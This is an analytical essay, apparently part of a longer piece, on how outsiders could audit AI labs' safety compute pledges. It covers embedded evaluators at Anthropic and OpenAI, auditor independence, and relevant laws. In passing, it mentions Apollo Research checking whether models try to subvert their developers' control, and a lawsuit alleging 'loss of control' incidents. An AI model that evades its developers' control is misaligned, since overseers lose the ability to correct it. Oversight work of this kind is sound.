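An embedded evaluator could notice a shortage while it is happening, whereas an audit like this covers a quarter that has already ended. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He described this as the step that would let outsiders verify any promise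 to slow down. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

A promise of compute for safety research is a safety commitment, so checking one would fall within the job Amodei described.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to these in public without revealing what was removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information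 with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

These are good terms, and METR seems to have had to bargain for them. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. An audit of a compute pledge on those terms would be nearly worthless, because the lab could suppress a bad result. The middle tier would be enough for such an audit, because evaluators can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly challenge.

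OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Free discussion only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance |
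| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, which is less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the company's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are real investigations of important questions, but the evaluators have much less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Slack is probably one of the first places an auditor would look for a refused request for chips. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees,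 that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

thezvi makes the most important criticism about budgets, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's evaluators could therefore do everything they agreed to in this first phase and still learn nothing about the 20 per cent promise. That could change later. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a first project of six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it in early 2027 with a longer one, in which Transluce would learn how test results influence decisions to release models.

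Any auditor of resources should insist on the right to report a lab's refusal to confirm information. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo Research has this right at OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. It can also tell the public what conditions it worked under and which questions it couldn't answer. With the same right, an auditor checking resources could report that a lab wouldn't show it the scheduler's log.

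Six people may be too few for the broader job. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team this size will spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of documents and will inevitably leave something unreviewed. That is a fair objection to treating METR's presence as proof that Anthropic is safe, but it is much weaker against a narrow audit of one promise, for which 60 well-chosen jobs may be enough.

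### What METR learned from Anthropic's data

METR had already shown how much outsiders can find out. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in a project separate from the embedded team. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company gave them data on training, compute and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, adds in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that they saw headcount data and held about 15 interviews. It reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, which over 11 weeks is only about six months' work for one person.

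The access changed the estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, which didn't include the newest unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

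METR was also confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain the speed-up, a conclusion outsiders could hardly have reached from public information alone. So an outside team has already obtained a lab's compute data, kept it secret and used it to answer a question. An auditor of safety compute would need similar but more detailed records.

The review also shows why auditors should be careful with interviews. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Researchers may be just as unreliable about how much compute they needed, so an auditor should compare what they remember with their written requests.

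The public, however, has to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe which important evidence was missing. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

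McCandlish's second reason is a serious one for secrets about how to train models, but it hardly applies to a safety budget. A competitor would learn very little from reading that Anthropic's alignment researchers had received 4.6 per cent of its research compute instead of the 5 per cent it had promised. Yet in its October announcement, Anthropic named compute as an example of commercially sensitive information, although a month earlier it had listed compute allocation among the things the public should be able to track. The two positions are compatible if the company keeps its total compute secret and publishes the shares. Where even a share would reveal too much, the auditor could publish a range, or just report whether the lab had delivered the promised minimum.

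At least one lab has invited back an evaluator that criticised it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a poorly designed staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access three months later. METR then agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

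METR designed the November review to measure the speed of research, not whether safety researchers got the staff and chips they needed. None of OpenAI's four pilots aims to check staffing and chips either. METR's embedded team at Anthropic is best placed to do so, since it can report on the company's practices and commitments.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts see as a threat to independence. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to judge the lab leniently, even if nobody asks it to.

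Money creates the same problem. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the labs, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although it accepts free use of their models, which it needs for its research. Other evaluators have closer ties to the labs. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Accenture, which Anthropic has also engaged as an evaluator, has a business helping companies adopt Claude. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be too large for its Claude business to count as dependence, but an auditor of Anthropic's promises would be better off without such a business.

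An experiment in India suggests that auditors can be much more truthful when the companies they check don't choose or pay them. Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat normally picked and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a study of 473 plants in which the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

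The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure than alignment research. But a regulator could copy all of the changes. Labs would pay into a common fund, the regulator would assign each lab an auditor, and a second team would recheck some of the jobs the auditor had sampled. With so few labs and qualified organisations, the assignment wouldn't be very random, but labs could no longer hire a friendlier auditor.

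American law takes a milder approach to financial audits. Since 2002, it has required a committee of a listed company's board, rather than the managers whose accounts are being examined, to hire the auditor. The audit firm must change its lead partner on the audit every five years and can't sell the company most kinds of consulting. Any lab could adopt these rules for its safety auditors now.

None of this helps if the lab can end the arrangement. OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months, and no law requires it to renew them. Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners when they find something embarrassing. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

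Bank examiners have also failed despite having access and legal authority. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had seen many of the problems, but nobody had made the bank fix them in time. A report that a safety team got half its promised compute would likewise be useless if nobody had to respond to it.

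### What the law lets an examiner see

Two American states have laws on frontier AI that give officials some information about the labs, but neither law was designed to track safety budgets.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The framework must describe how the company governs its safety procedures, but the law doesn't require the company to disclose how many safety staff it has or how much compute they get. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

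SB 53 could still help indirectly. It bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. If a lab committed in its framework to giving safety a share of its compute, lying about that share could violate SB 53. Otherwise, the lie would fall under general consumer-protection or securities law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. The department already examines banks, so its staff know how to question a company's records, though not necessarily its alignment research. The law mainly covers safety protocols and incidents, and doesn't require developers to report a safety team's resources. To examine those resources, the office would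 have to decide that they are relevant to whether a company follows its protocol.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, but how much they could reveal about resources depends on what the auditors have to check. An audit that compares a lab's conduct with its published framework will cover the safety budget only if the framework mentions one. The outside auditor in the White House accord is similarly limited to checking whether a company's controls work.

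Two California bills dealt with the auditors themselves. As drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify that a developer met safety standards. Both ideas would make it easier to find a trustworthy examiner, but a register wouldn't give auditors access to a developer's logs.

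The European Union has the strongest powers. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the Commission demand any additional information it needs to judge whether the developer of a general-purpose model is complying. Developers must already document the computing power they used to train a model, but that record doesn't show how much safety researchers received. The code of practice goes further, with a clause on giving risk managers enough staff and compute. An official checking compliance with that clause could reasonably ask a signatory for headcounts and cluster records, and the Commission can fine a company for supplying misleading information.

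The EU is therefore the only one of these authorities with a fairly clear way to check safety staffing and compute. The information would go to officials rather than the public, because the act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and the checks may not cover long-term research.

Lawsuits can uncover documents that regulators never request. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta counted 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", and he accused the company of valuing growth and rapid development above safety. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. Any records of what OpenAI's safety staff asked for and received are much more relevant to this case than they were to Musk's. But a settlement could end the case before any of those documents became public.

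### What investors and employees can find out

Anthropic's stock market listing, which raised a record $81 billion according to WPXI, also brought new disclosure duties. A listed American company must publish audited accounts, the number of people it employs and any staffing measures its managers focus on, if investors would consider them important. Starting with their reports for 2027, listed companies must also break down their main expenses into categories such as pay and depreciation.

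None of these rules requires a safety budget, but they show that a lab can divide up its compute when it has to. The lab accounts that Gan used already separate the compute that serves customers from the rest. Splitting the rest into safety and everything else would be harder only because people would disagree about what counts as safety.

A listed lab that published a figure for its safety spending would have good reason to get it right, because shareholders can sue over false statements that affect the value of their shares. But the lab's lawyers would argue that the figure was too small to matter. A lab that spent $300 million on alignment research instead of $500 million would probably have higher profits that year. An investor would need to show that the false figure had hidden a risk to the business, such as having to withdraw a model later.

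Employees are more likely than investors to know that a figure is false. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report to the authorities or their superiors a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but most frontier researchers work in the United States.

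A researcher who discovers that a lab has quietly halved its alignment compute may fall outside these protections. Breaking a voluntary promise isn't necessarily illegal, and it is hard to call an experiment that was never run a specific danger when nobody knows what it would have found. Only a journalist may be interested, and SB 53 doesn't protect leaks to journalists.

Federal securities law covers some of this gap. It protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Its rules also bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it. In 2024, people with knowledge of OpenAI complained to the commission that the company had used its agreements this way.

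These laws can help only if the company has made a precise claim in a document it can be held to, such as its safety framework or prospectus. A researcher who could produce a written promise of "5 per cent of research compute, every quarter" and a scheduler's log showing 2 per cent would have something definite to report and a much better chance of keeping their job.
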